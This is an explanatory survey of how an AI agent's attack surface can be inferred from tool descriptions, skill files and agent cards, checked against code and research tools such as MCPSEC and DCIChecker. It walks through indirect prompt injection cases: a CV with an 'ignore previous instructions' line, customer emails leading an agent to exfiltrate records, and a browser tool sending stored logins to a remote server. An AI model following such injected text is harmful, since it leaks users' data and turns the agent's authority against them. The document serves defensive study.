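# Inferring an AI agent's attack surface from its description

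## What an agent's attack surface is and what describes it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function that software runs at the model's request, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. Tools can let an agent alter files, spend money and pass data to strangers, whereas a chatbot without them can only produce text. An outsider who influences the agent can try to misuse those abilities. The agent's attack surface consists of its tools, the permissions those tools have, and the routes by which an attacker can influence the agent or get data out.

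People who install, buy or oversee an agent often know its attack surface only from a description, which may be a list of tools, a folder of instructions, a vendor's documentation, or the agent's own answer when someone asks what it can do. These descriptions often differ from the code behind them, so it matters how much a reader can safely infer from the text alone.

### How an agent uses its tools

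Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. The user works in an application called the host, which connects to servers through a component called the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, uses a weather lookup as its example.

The client first requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one. The weather tool's definition has a name (get_weather), a one-line description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts, in this case a city name or zip code. The model receives these definitions along with the user's request. If the user asks about New York, the model selects the weather tool and writes a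 call with "New York" as the location. The client forwards the call, the server runs the tool's code, and the result (72°F, partly cloudy) goes back to the model. The model then calls another tool or, if the task is finished, answers the user.

The model never sees the server's code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a "visibility gap" in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They illustrate it with a different weather tool, whose code also stores each city the user asks about, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The description mentions only the weather, so both the model and the user would take the tool for a simple query.

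The specification also allows a server to change its list of tools over time and to return different tools to callers with different authorization. Someone who fetches the list from an ordinary account could see fewer tools than an agent running under an administrator account.

### Instructions hidden in data

Outsiders can attack an agent through the return step, in which a tool's output goes back to the model. The output joins the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model is likely to fetch, without ever talking to the model.

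The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives a harmless example. An employer uses a language model to screen job applications, and a candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human recruiter would not notice the text, but the model reads it with the rest of the CV and may follow the instruction.

Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions found in data, or mark for the model which text is data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats such measures as an attempt to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make it. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a party with real authority whom someone without authority can talk into using it. On this view,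 the damage depends mainly on how much authority the model has. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, a method for assessing the risks of a particular agent, reach the same position by comparing injected text to malicious code, since both run with whatever capabilities their host already has.

### Tools, permissions and threat exposure

A reader who wants to know what an injected instruction could achieve has three things to infer.

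The first part of an agent's attack surface is its tools, but their number is a poor guide to its size. A weather lookup does one thing, whereas a shell tool, which runs operating-system commands, can do nearly everything the computer allows. The attack surface also includes affordances, which are things the agent can do whether or not anyone listed them. Van hamme and colleagues describe an affordance that would not appear in a tool list. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, handle files, browse the web and send messages, can write a reply containing an image address with private data in it. The messaging app Telegram fetches the image automatically, which sends the data out with the request.

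Permissions are the authority that the session or account gives the tools. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that permission rules in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sit in settings that an organization can distribute to all its developers and that individuals can customize. Two people with the same agent and tools can therefore give it quite different powers, which can have a large effect on risk. In one of the OpenClaw scenarios, a developer makes a routine request and the model writes a database command that omits the clause limiting which records to change, corrupting customers' bookings. A read-only database account would make this impossible, and Van hamme and colleagues lower their risk rating from high to moderate on that change alone.

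Threat exposure covers who can put text in front of the agent and how data can get out. Techzine reports that OpenAI's list of routes in includes emails, attachments, shared documents, social media and websites. Greshake and colleagues add that an attacker can promote a poisoned page in search results, trick users into pasting malicious text themselves, or plant a short instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

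The routes by which data can leave are just as easy to miss. In the main OpenClaw case, a solo developer runs a booking platform and lets the agent handle customer support. A malicious customer sends an email with instructions hidden in an attachment, and the agent queries other customers' records and sends them out through a shell command, an email or an image link. Putting the shell in a sandbox without network access closes only the shell route. Email and messaging run outside the sandbox, so the risk stays at the top rating.

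These parts interact. The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Each of these is ordinary, but an attacker who controls one piece of content the agent reads can use the combination to steal the data. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on how servers label their tools, conclude that risk is a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. For example, whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do.

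The author of a tool can state what the tool does, but cannot know which account it will run under, which other tools the agent will have, or who will email its user. Even an honest and complete tool description therefore leaves most of the agent's permissions and exposure unstated.

### The kinds of description

Five sorts of text describe agents and their parts. They differ in who writes them and in how much of them any software enforces.

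| Description | Writer | Usual readers | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool metadata | The server's developer | The model; users, where the application displays it | The format of the definition and of the data going in and out |
| Skill files | The skill's author | The model; people browsing a registry | The format of the header |
| Agent cards | The operator of the agent | Other agents and their developers | Some communication features; a signature, if both sides choose to use one |
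| Product documentation and system cards | The vendor or model developer | Buyers, users, researchers | Nothing |
| The agent's own answers | The model, on request | Whoever asked | Nothing |

MCP tool metadata includes optional labels, called annotations, that describe a tool's behavior. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside its own environment. By default, an unlabeled tool counts as one that can make destructive changes and interact with the outside world. The labels are only hints, and during the original review Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. The project compromised by requiring clients to distrust the labels unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers acknowledge that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, and they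 recommend network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee. The Model Context Protocol overview states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and leaves consent and access control to the people who build the applications.

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows with the authority it already has. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a short header giving a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The agent loads only those two fields at startup. It reads the rest of the file once it decides to use the skill, then opens scripts and reference documents as the task requires. A person who reads only the header therefore sees what the agent uses to choose the skill, but not the instructions it then follows. The format's validator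 checks the header's form and naming, not whether the description is true. An optional field lists tools for the skill, but Anthropic notes that in Claude Code this list does not restrict which tools the agent can use.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) divides a skill by function instead of by file. Metadata describes the skill's purpose to users and registries, while code and instructions govern what happens when the skill runs. A header line that orders the agent to use the skill every time therefore counts as an instruction, even though it sits where a reader expects a description.

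Agent cards belong to Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025 to let one agent delegate work to another. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card as "a self-describing manifest for an agent". It sits at a fixed web address and lists where to reach the agent, how to log in and what skills the agent offers. (A "skill" on a card is an advertised service with a name, tags and examples, unrelated to the folders above.) Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the client cannot see its tools, memory, model or plans. The card's "capabilities" field doesn't reveal these either, since it covers communication features such as streaming. An agent whose card does not offer push notifications must return an error when asked for them, but no comparable rule requires the skill entries to match what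 the agent does. Other agents read those entries when deciding where to send work, and Ghumare finds the examples "closer to product copy than to documentation".

An operator can sign a card cryptographically, though in the agent framework AG2 both signing and checking are optional, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since someone with a particular key signed it. It does not show that the signer is trustworthy, as Ghumare stresses in the second part of the guide, or that the card is accurate. Ghumare also relays a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that an attacker can inject instructions into a card's descriptions and example prompts, which then enter the prompt of the agent reading the card. Tool descriptions carry the same risk, so the text describing an attack surface is also part of that surface.

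Product documentation describes the whole agent, so it can cover details that the author of a single tool cannot, such as which accounts the agent connects to and when it asks for approval. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Both are written in prose for human readers, and the vendor decides what to include.

An agent's own answer is the least fixed of the five, because the model composes it anew each time from its training, its instructions and whatever tool definitions are in its context. Answering gives the model no extra access to the code behind its tools, so an error in a tool's description is likely to reappear in the answer.

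### Evidence to set against a description

A description can only be right or wrong relative to something else, and there are three main candidates.

Code shows what a component could do, including paths that rarely run. An auditor can search code without running it, which is called static analysis, but this can miss some behavior. The tools that Wu and colleagues built miss certain data flows from one file to another, as well as functions that a program selects only while running. An auditor also needs an installation's permission rules, accounts, credentials and network limits, which make up its configuration, because the code doesn't show what the component is authorized to do there.

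Recorded behavior, whether from logs or from running a component in isolation in a sandbox, proves that the component did something. Not seeing a behavior is much weaker evidence that the component can't do it, because the trigger may never have come up.

Professional assessors combine these sources. Van hamme and colleagues begin by collecting architecture documents, source code, deployment configurations and any existing security documents, then use them to draw a diagram of how data moves and where the level of trust changes. Prose descriptions are one of several inputs, so a reader who has only the description is attempting the same job without most of the material.

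### Declared and actual capabilities

Comparing a description with the facts requires a common vocabulary. Wu and colleagues use a list of 29 capabilities in seven categories: network, filesystem, process execution, environment, encoding, credentials and instruction-level threats. Let D be the set of capabilities that a description declares, and A the set that the agent or component actually has. Two differences follow:

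- Under-declaration is A minus D, the capabilities that are present but not stated.
- Over-declaration is D minus A, the capabilities that are stated but not present.

A hypothetical invoice assistant's description lists only reading files and using the network, but the assistant can also run shell commands and read stored credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

- D = {file reading, network access}
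- A = {file reading, network access, shell, credentials}
- A minus D = {shell, credentials}
- D minus A = {} (empty)

Two standard measures, recall and precision, summarize the comparison. Recall is the share of the real capabilities that the description mentions, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Precision is the share of the stated capabilities that are real, here 2 of 2, or 100%. If the vendor adds a calendar feature to the description but never builds it, precision falls to 2 of 3 and recall stays at 50%. The same measures apply to any method of detection. An auditing program's recall is the share of real problems it finds, and its precision is the share of its findings that are real.

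Such figures can mislead because they weight all capabilities equally, although shell access matters far more than most. They also depend on how finely the vocabulary divides capabilities. If it lists file writing separately, the assistant's shell access adds file writing to A, which grows to five members, and recall drops to 2 of 5 although the assistant hasn't changed. A set also has no order, so it cannot show that one capability feeds another. Wu and colleagues therefore also record chains, such as a script that reads a credential, encodes it and sends it over the network.

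Shi and colleagues split the comparison differently, into a tool's functionality and its side effects, meaning changes or data transfers beyond its main job. A mismatch in functionality counts as an inconsistency in either direction, but a side effect counts only if it is undisclosed, so disclosing an effect that the tool never produces is not an inconsistency.

That asymmetry reflects a common judgment in security work that under-declaration is the more serious fault. If a supplier sends the invoice assistant an invoice with hidden instructions, a manager who relied on the description would expect, at worst, that the contents of some files might leak. But the attacker can also collect passwords and run commands. Nobody considered those possibilities when approving the assistant or set up controls for them. Wu and colleagues describe such capabilities as undisclosed privilege, exercised without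 authorization from the user or platform.

Over-declaration usually does less harm. A user picks a tool for a feature it lacks, and the task fails. But if a platform grants every permission a component declares, an over-declared component receives permissions it doesn't need, and an attacker who takes control of the component can use them.

### Capability, risk and intent

Even a perfect description of the invoice assistant would not make it safe. The two capabilities it does declare, file reading and network access, are enough to complete the lethal trifecta when the files include both private records and invoices from strangers. The risk therefore depends on what the files contain as well as on what the assistant can do.

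Van hamme and colleagues calculate risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. Impact depends on what is at stake in a given deployment, so the same shell tool could rate very high on a machine full of customer records and very low on an empty one. Likelihood depends on the skill the attack requires, the attacker's skill, and the controls in the way. The easiest path to each objective sets that objective's likelihood, and the hardest objective sets the overall likelihood because the attack must achieve all of them. The malicious customer in the booking case has two objectives, steering the agent and getting the data out. Steering stays easy whatever the developer does, because reading customers' email is the agent's job. The risk falls to moderate only when the developer limits whom the agent can email and strips data-carrying links from its messages.

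An undeclared capability may come from an attacker, or from a developer who updated the code but forgot to update the description. Shi and colleagues count a mismatch regardless of motive, and note that their weather tool may store queries for a benign purpose, such as later recommendations. Wu and colleagues add a step that classifies each mismatch as developer oversight or adversarial intent. Harm can also occur without malicious intent, as the corrupted bookings show.

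A count of undeclared capabilities therefore does not measure how many agents are dangerous, let alone malicious. But an agent is still exposed when the omission was innocent, because an attacker who injects an instruction can use a capability the developer forgot to mention as easily as one that was hidden.

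## Predicting weaknesses from descriptions alone

Tool descriptions rarely mention weaknesses, but a reader who knows how software usually works can infer some of them. If a tool fetches web pages for a model, text written by strangers will probably reach the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this kind of inference in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*. They built a program, MCPSEC, that reads only the names, descriptions and input schemas of MCP tools. In a test on 177 tools, it flagged 94 of the 95 that the researchers had confirmed as vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

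The term "no-box" contrasts with white-box testing, where the tester has the code, and black-box testing, where the tester can at least use the running system and watch how it responds. Sometimes a tester can do neither. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a server that handles all of a company's credit card payments, which a hired tester may not touch in case it breaks. MCP servers can pose a similar problem. Of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP Registry, 3,007 (16.0%) ran remotely and offered neither a package to download nor a link to source code. Testing a live server can also endanger other people, because the tester may have to plant attack text where their agents will read it.

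### From a description to a possible attack

Let M be a system's description and I(M) the set of all programs that would do what M describes. The real program, I\*, belongs to this set, but the reader doesn't know which member it is. Zhang and colleagues define two grades of prediction:

- A weakness is necessary if every program in I(M) has it.
- A weakness is plausible if at least one program in I(M) has it.

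Source code rules out most of the candidate programs, and each observation of the running system rules out those that could not have behaved that way. The reader never has to identify I\* exactly, because many programs share the few properties that matter to an attacker.

Their example is HotCRP, whose documentation describes a search box for submitted papers. Any program that fits the documentation must pass the user's search text to a database query. This is an irreducible data flow, meaning the minimum movement of data that every matching program contains. It raises the possibility of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into the search box and the database runs them. The weakness is plausible but not certain, because a careful programmer can use a parameterized query, which keeps the user's text separate from the command.

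To reach a testable claim, the analyst makes assumptions about whatever the description leaves open, for instance that the program pastes the search text straight into the command. The result is a speculated data flow. Zhang and colleagues keep doubtful flows at this stage, accepting false leads to miss fewer weaknesses. The analyst then checks each flow against the conditions that the attack requires, and writes up each one that meets them as a "Theory-of-Concept", a short attack scenario that states who the attacker is, what access the attacker needs, what the scenario assumes about the code and what harm would follow. Security researchers usually demonstrate a weakness with a proof of concept, which is an attack that runs. A Theory-of-Concept can't run, but it gives someone with access to the system something specific to try.

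Almost any tool could conceivably be implemented with some flaw, so plausible weaknesses are easy to find. The method's value therefore depends on how well the analyst judges which assumptions about the implementation are likely to be true.

### How MCPSEC makes its predictions

Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server and an outside attacker who can place text somewhere the tool will read, such as a web page or a comment on a shared project. The flow of interest runs from that source, through the tool, into the model's context. Whether the flow is dangerous depends on four conditions:

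- **Payload fidelity.** The attacker's text has to arrive more or less intact. A summary may lose it.
- **Attacker controllability.** The attacker needs a way to write to the source, either publicly or through an account on the platform.
- **Semantic expressiveness.** The output has to be able to carry an instruction. Free text can, while a hash or an ID number cannot.
- **Sanitization.** The tool must not filter out or neutralize instructions before it returns the text.

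MCPSEC uses a language model for the judgments and ordinary code for the bookkeeping. In the main test the model was GPT-5.4.

1. The model reads the descriptions of all the server's tools and lists the data sources and stores that almost certainly exist, such as an external service or a database. It then goes through the tools one at a time and adds components that the text doesn't mention but that could well exist, such as a cache.
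2. For each tool, the model predicts which way data moves, whether an attacker could have written any of it, and how the tool changes it on the way.
3. Ordinary code joins these predictions into complete paths and discards any that don't connect an attacker's source to the tool's output.
4. The model rates each remaining path on the four conditions and writes a scenario for each one it considers vulnerable. One such path is enough for MCPSEC to flag the tool.

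In one MCPSEC scenario, an attacker uses a Slack tool for editing user groups to write instructions into a group's description field. When someone else asks an agent to change the group's name, the tool returns the whole updated record to the model, including the attacker's text. The source code supports this scenario. MCPSEC needed only the tool's published definition to identify it, but a black-box tester could confirm it only with a paid Slack workspace and permission to manage groups.

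### The test on 20 servers

The researchers randomly selected 20 of 86 popular servers and sampled up to ten tools from each. The servers covered web search, browser control, workplace platforms such as GitHub and Slack, and cloud infrastructure. All were open source, so that the researchers could check the predictions against code that MCPSEC did not receive.

To confirm which tools were vulnerable, they planted a harmless marker in a source they controlled, such as the body of a GitHub issue, and called the tool to see whether the marker came back. If it did, they replaced the marker with real attack text inside their own copy of the server, to keep the attack text off public services. They counted a tool as vulnerable if the text reached its output in a form that could still act as an instruction, and confirmed 95 tools this way.

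MCPSEC found 94 of the 95, a recall of 98.9%, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. A simple agent using the same model, task and risk criteria found 81 (85.3%). It could revise its answer but did not build up data flows. Twelve of its 14 misses involved workplace platforms. The agent tended to treat an action such as merging a pull request (a proposed change to code) as a trusted exchange with GitHub. MCPSEC examined the individual fields in GitHub's reply and identified the pull request's title as text that other users can write.

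In one case the researchers turned a scenario into a working attack. Chrome's developer tools server offers agents a tool that runs JavaScript in the current web page. When the researchers asked an agent to summarize a page containing hidden instructions, it used this tool to send the browser's stored login data to a remote server. The test used fake login data and the unmodified public version of the developer tools server.

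### How many flags were false alarms

More than half the sampled tools were vulnerable. Flagging every tool would have given perfect recall, and MCPSEC flagged most of them, 143 of 177.

Zhang and colleagues report no precision figure, because the 82 unconfirmed tools are not necessarily safe. Some needed a paid subscription, and testing others would have deleted something or exposed strangers to the attack. The share of flagged tools that they confirmed is therefore a lower bound on precision. The table also includes two runs of MCPSEC with other models.

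| Method | Tools flagged | Confirmed tools found | Share of flags confirmed | Confirmed tools among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 177 | 95 | 54% | none left |
| MCPSEC, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 164 | 95 | 58% | 0 of 13 |
| MCPSEC, Qwen3.8-27B | 154 | 95 | 62% | 0 of 23 |
| MCPSEC, GPT-5.4 | 143 | 94 | 66% | 1 of 34 |
| Simple agent, GPT-5.4 | 98 | 81 | 83% | 14 of 79 |

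MCPSEC flagged 143 tools, of which 94 were vulnerable. Picking 143 at random would find about 77, so the improvement is real but modest. The simple agent was much more selective, flagging 98 tools, of which 81 were vulnerable, compared with about 53 expected by chance. MCPSEC is more useful for ruling tools out, since only one of the 34 it left unflagged was a confirmed case, although those 34 are less than a fifth of the sample. With DeepSeek, MCPSEC flagged every confirmed case but left only 13 tools unflagged.

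The researchers also read the code of the 143 flagged tools and judged 105 of the attack scenarios (73.4%) plausible, 3 partly plausible and 35 (24.5%) implausible. They then ran the tools with harmless inputs, and 104 (72.7%) returned outside content that could carry an instruction. An implausible scenario doesn't prove that the tool is safe, since an attacker might attack it in another way. Still, the three checks together suggest that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the flags were sound.

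Members of the research team made these judgments, with at least two people rating each tool. They gave identical answers 83.3% of the time before discussing their disagreements, a figure that isn't corrected for chance agreement. The raters assigned their own risk labels without seeing MCPSEC's, but they had to read each attack scenario to judge it, which may have made them more inclined to accept it.

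Some of what looks like GPT-5.4's inference from the descriptions could also be memory. Twelve of the 20 servers are official products and many are widely used, so the model may have seen their code during training even though the researchers kept it out of the prompt. A test on closed servers would settle this, but outsiders can't easily check those servers' tools.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger survey, used a language model to sort 12,230 MCP tools by their descriptions. (Its system, MCP-SEC, is unrelated to MCPSEC.) The model looked for tools that take in outside content, read private data or send data out, the three ingredients of Willison's lethal trifecta. Its labels had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 85.5% against human labels. But the human reviewers also worked from the descriptions, and they could see the model's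 reasoning. The figures therefore show that people and the model read the descriptions in much the same way, not that the descriptions were accurate.

The description stage marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky. When Zhao and colleagues ran tools in a real application, they confirmed a risky capability in 1,062, or 19% of those marked. Many of the rest may well have had one too, since about 30% of the servers needed credentials that were hard to obtain and others would not run reliably. The true precision could therefore be almost anywhere above 19%. In both studies, the researchers could not rule out a predicted weakness in a tool they could not run.

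### Details the text leaves out

The code and descriptions differed most on what a tool returns and in what form. When expert raters had read only the descriptions, they agreed with 86.7% of MCPSEC's labels for expressiveness and 83.9% for fidelity. After they read the code, agreement fell to 62.9% and 67.1%. MCPSEC's labels had not changed, so the drop came entirely from the raters revising their judgments. With only the descriptions, they had made many of the same mistakes as MCPSEC.

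Predictions failed most often because the tool cut the outside content down to something like an ID, a count or a status code. This happened in 24 of the 38 scenarios that the raters judged implausible or only partly plausible. In 22, the tool summarized or reformatted the content in a way that removed the attack text (some scenarios failed for more than one reason). Only 6 failed because the developer had built an effective filter. A description such as "updates a record" doesn't specify whether the tool returns the full record, which could contain attack text, or just "OK".

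Sanitization was hard to infer for a different reason: developers seldom write about security. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classifies the descriptions of 1,856 MCP tools. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and 7.00% included any security restriction, warning against misuse or limit on access. Among descriptions of individual parameters, 1.83% did. Because nearly all descriptions omit security, a reader can't infer anything about a particular tool from the omission.

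In this case, knowing what MCP developers typically do was more informative than reading the tool descriptions closely. In the code, 92.3% of the flagged tools applied no sanitization, so always guessing "none" would have been right that often, whereas MCPSEC's labels matched the code in 69.2% of cases. When the raters disagreed with MCPSEC based on the descriptions alone, it was usually because MCPSEC had labeled a tool as partially protected and they saw no sign of that protection.

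### Why prompt injection is a favorable case

Fetching outside content and returning it to a model is almost the weakness itself, so a description that mentions the fetching already reveals most of the answer. Every server in the sample also used at least one outside data source, because the researchers required it.

In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) give a sense of how common this weakness is compared with others. They ran their system, which works from source code instead of descriptions, on 43 publicly available agents. Of the 1,920 risky paths that remained after checking, 1,692 (88%) were routes for indirect prompt injection. The rest included 107 ways to run an attacker's code, 64 flaws in database queries and 16 exposed credentials. Some of these depended on details that an ordinary description wouldn't mention, such as a password written into the code or a missing login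 check.

Zhang and colleagues expect no-box analysis to extend to weaknesses that follow from a tool's purpose, including SQL injection and path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside the intended folder. They expect it to work poorly for memory corruption and for errors that depend on exact timing. They have tested it only on prompt injection.

They also test it using a generous definition of success. They count a tool as vulnerable if attack text can reach the model, whether or not the model follows it, because compliance varies with the model and the wording of the attack, while the path stays the same. That makes sense for auditing a tool, since its developer can't know which model will use it. But it means that attacks on the 95 tools counted as vulnerable would not necessarily succeed. When Zhao and colleagues tried to steal a file using the same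 three tools with seven models, the attack worked nearly every time on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but never on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When the description is false or the tools combine

The theory assumes that M is true. If a description is false, the real program may lie outside I(M), and then even a "necessary" weakness may not exist.

An incomplete description causes a subtler problem. The weather tool from Shi and colleagues reports queries to an analytics service, but it also provides the weather, so it belongs to I(M) and the leak counts as plausible. But every other hidden behavior a weather tool could have also counts as plausible, and the reader has no reason to suspect this one in particular. Santra and colleagues make the same criticism of a program that lists threats from a system's description, saying that it "inherits whatever the description leaves out". They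 cite earlier work that found mismatches between descriptions and code in 10% to 13% of cases.

Tools can also create a weakness together that none of them has alone. Santra and colleagues give the example of an agent with two tools. The first, described as "Return headlines for a topic", keeps its access token for the news service in memory that the tools share. The second, described as "Sync the user's preferences", sends everything in that memory, including the token, to a different server. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither mentions the shared memory, so a person could read them side by side without suspecting a leak. MCPSEC would also miss it because it examines tools one at a time and considers only attacks that begin with outside content.

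Some combinations are easier to foresee. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains of three tools, one for each part of the lethal trifecta. In nine of the chains, the tools came from different servers. They tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection, and it was hard to lead the model from one to the next. A reader with all three descriptions could have seen that each of these chains was possible, but someone deciding whether to install one more server usually looks only at that server's description.

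Santra and colleagues conclude that an auditor should derive an agent's capabilities from its code. Their system uses static analysis to trace how data moves, and uses a language model only for questions of meaning, such as whether a check is meant to enforce permissions. On 24 agents they had labeled by hand, it scored 98.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Language models given the same code without the static analysis scored 81.4%, even with the best of 12 setups chosen for each agent. In a separate test on hidden leaks, the models usually identified the secret and the point where it escaped, but they got the steps in between wrong 40% of the time, compared with 7% for the full system. Language models thus have trouble following data through an agent even when they have all of its code, and a description gives them far less information.

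The code-based approach covers only Python agents and marks code it cannot resolve as unknown. It also cannot analyze the 16% of registry servers that publish no code. For those servers, the realistic alternative to a prediction from the description is often no analysis at all. A first pass over all 3,007 of them would cost about $5,000 at $1.65 each, or somewhat more because the test capped each server at ten tools.

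### What a full threat model needs

Predicting that hostile text can reach an agent is one part of assessing its attack surface. MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues applied to the OpenClaw assistant, covers the rest. The analyst first lists the assets worth protecting and asks the owner how bad it would be to lose each one. The analyst then works backward from each serious outcome to the ways an attacker or an accident could cause it in that installation.

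| Input to MATRA | In the OpenClaw case | Available from tool descriptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Seven, including a production database and a file of passwords and access keys | No |
| Cost of losing them | The owner's ratings, which put eight of nine harmful outcomes at "high" | No |
| Possible attackers | Customers, competitors and opportunistic outsiders, with accidents as a fourth source | In part, where a description names the outside content |
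| Paths for data | Shell commands can run inside a sandbox, but messaging and browsing run outside it | In part, for each tool separately |
| Controls in place | Sandbox off by default, full write access to the database | No |

One of the OpenClaw scenarios shows why the missing rows matter. The developer asks the agent to research something online, and the agent reads a page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to run a database query that pairs every booking with every other booking. The result is so large that it uses up the database's capacity. The public website and the payment system use the same database, so the whole business goes offline. Van hamme and colleagues rate the risk of this scenario 9 out of 9.

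Someone with only the tool descriptions could predict some of the agent's weaknesses. The browser tool reads pages that strangers write, so MCPSEC could reasonably flag it, and the shell tool's description presumably mentions running commands. But neither description can reveal that the shell has the password to a live database, or that customers' payments depend on that database.

MATRA's extra inputs do not make its ratings accurate. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods depend on expert judgment and that analysts can include only the attacks they know about. They demonstrate the method on one installation and do not compare its ratings with the results of real attacks. MCPSEC addresses a much narrower question, but its results have been tested.

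### Automatic threat models and their answer keys

Several groups have tried to automate threat modeling by giving a language model a description of a whole system and asking it to list the threats. It has been hard to measure how well this works. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), which proposes one such tool, notes that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. *Auspex* (2025) studied real banking systems, each of which already had a threat model written by an expert, but practice varied too much between experts for the researchers to use these documents as an answer key.

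One solution is to use software whose makers put flaws in it on purpose, usually for training. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) does this with AzureGoat and the Vulnerable Bank Application. The researchers gave ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's established threat modeling tool the same architecture, data flow diagrams and written descriptions, then counted how many of the known flaws each tool's threats covered. ThreMoLIA covered more on both applications. However, coverage is a form of recall, so a tool can raise it by listing more threats, just as MCPSEC could raise its recall by flagging more tools. The user of an agent also normally gets much less information than diagrams of its components and data flows.

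Other results are less encouraging. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports on eight models, in 52 configurations, that applied STRIDE to threats against 5G phone networks. STRIDE is a standard scheme for sorting threats into types such as spoofing, tampering and denial of service. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for cloud systems, separates the quality of writing from that of analysis. Of the models it covers, all from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most sophisticated threat models but struggled to categorize threats correctly.

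## Tool descriptions compared with their code

Predictions made from a tool's description fail if the description is wrong, and the only way to find out is to check the code. Shi and colleagues examined 19,200 MCP tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and found that about one tool in ten had a description that didn't match its code. The most common mismatch was a description of features that didn't exist. Fewer tools did things their descriptions left out.

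### What counts as a mismatch

Shi and colleagues put their split between functionality and side effects into symbols. Functionality is Φ, and the set of side effects is Ψ. The claimed versions come from the tool's name, description and input schema, and the actual versions come from its code. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual)
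- Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed), meaning that the claimed effects do not include all the actual ones

They divide mismatches into seven types and illustrate each with a tool for finding files. The last column of the table, added here, applies the definition of an attack surface to their examples.

| Type | Description | What the code does | Attack surface compared with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
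| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name." | Also searches cloud storage | Larger, since the tool reaches another store of data |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches local files only | Smaller, unless the missing feature is a safeguard |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file | Larger |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files." | Searches by name | Impossible to tell from the text |
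| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name." | First builds an index of the whole disk | Larger, if an attacker can trigger it repeatedly |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name." | First gives every user of the computer full access to the folder | Larger |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Also uploads the search text | Larger |

### How DCIChecker compares text with code

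The program that Shi and colleagues built, DCIChecker, never runs a tool. It works in four steps:

1. It scans a server's source code for the usual ways of registering a tool in Python, and collects each tool's name, schema and description.
2. Starting from the tool's main function, it follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations such as network requests, commands and reads of environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys).
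3. It gives the text and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks two opposite questions. One prompt asks the model to check that they are consistent, and the other asks it to find inconsistencies. Each answer includes a verdict, a type and the reasons.
4. If the two answers match, DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, even just on the type, the model receives both sets of reasons and makes a final decision.

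The opposite questions are there because language models tend to go along with the way a question is framed.

The three-level limit seems to exclude little of the developers' own code. Of the tools the researchers measured, about 85% had call chains that ended within two levels, and 4.7% of the calls at the limit led to more of the project's own functions. But 43.3% of the calls at the limit went to outside libraries, which DCIChecker does not follow. DCIChecker could therefore miss a side effect inside a library unless the call itself is on its list of sensitive operations.

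### How common mismatches are

Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description at all. The usual Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, and some developers may not realize that without the comment, the tool has no description. A model then has only the tool's name and schema.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools with a usable description (11.20%), or 9.93% of all the tools. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool. An agent connected to three servers picked at random from this sample would have had about a 73% chance of getting at least one flagged tool.

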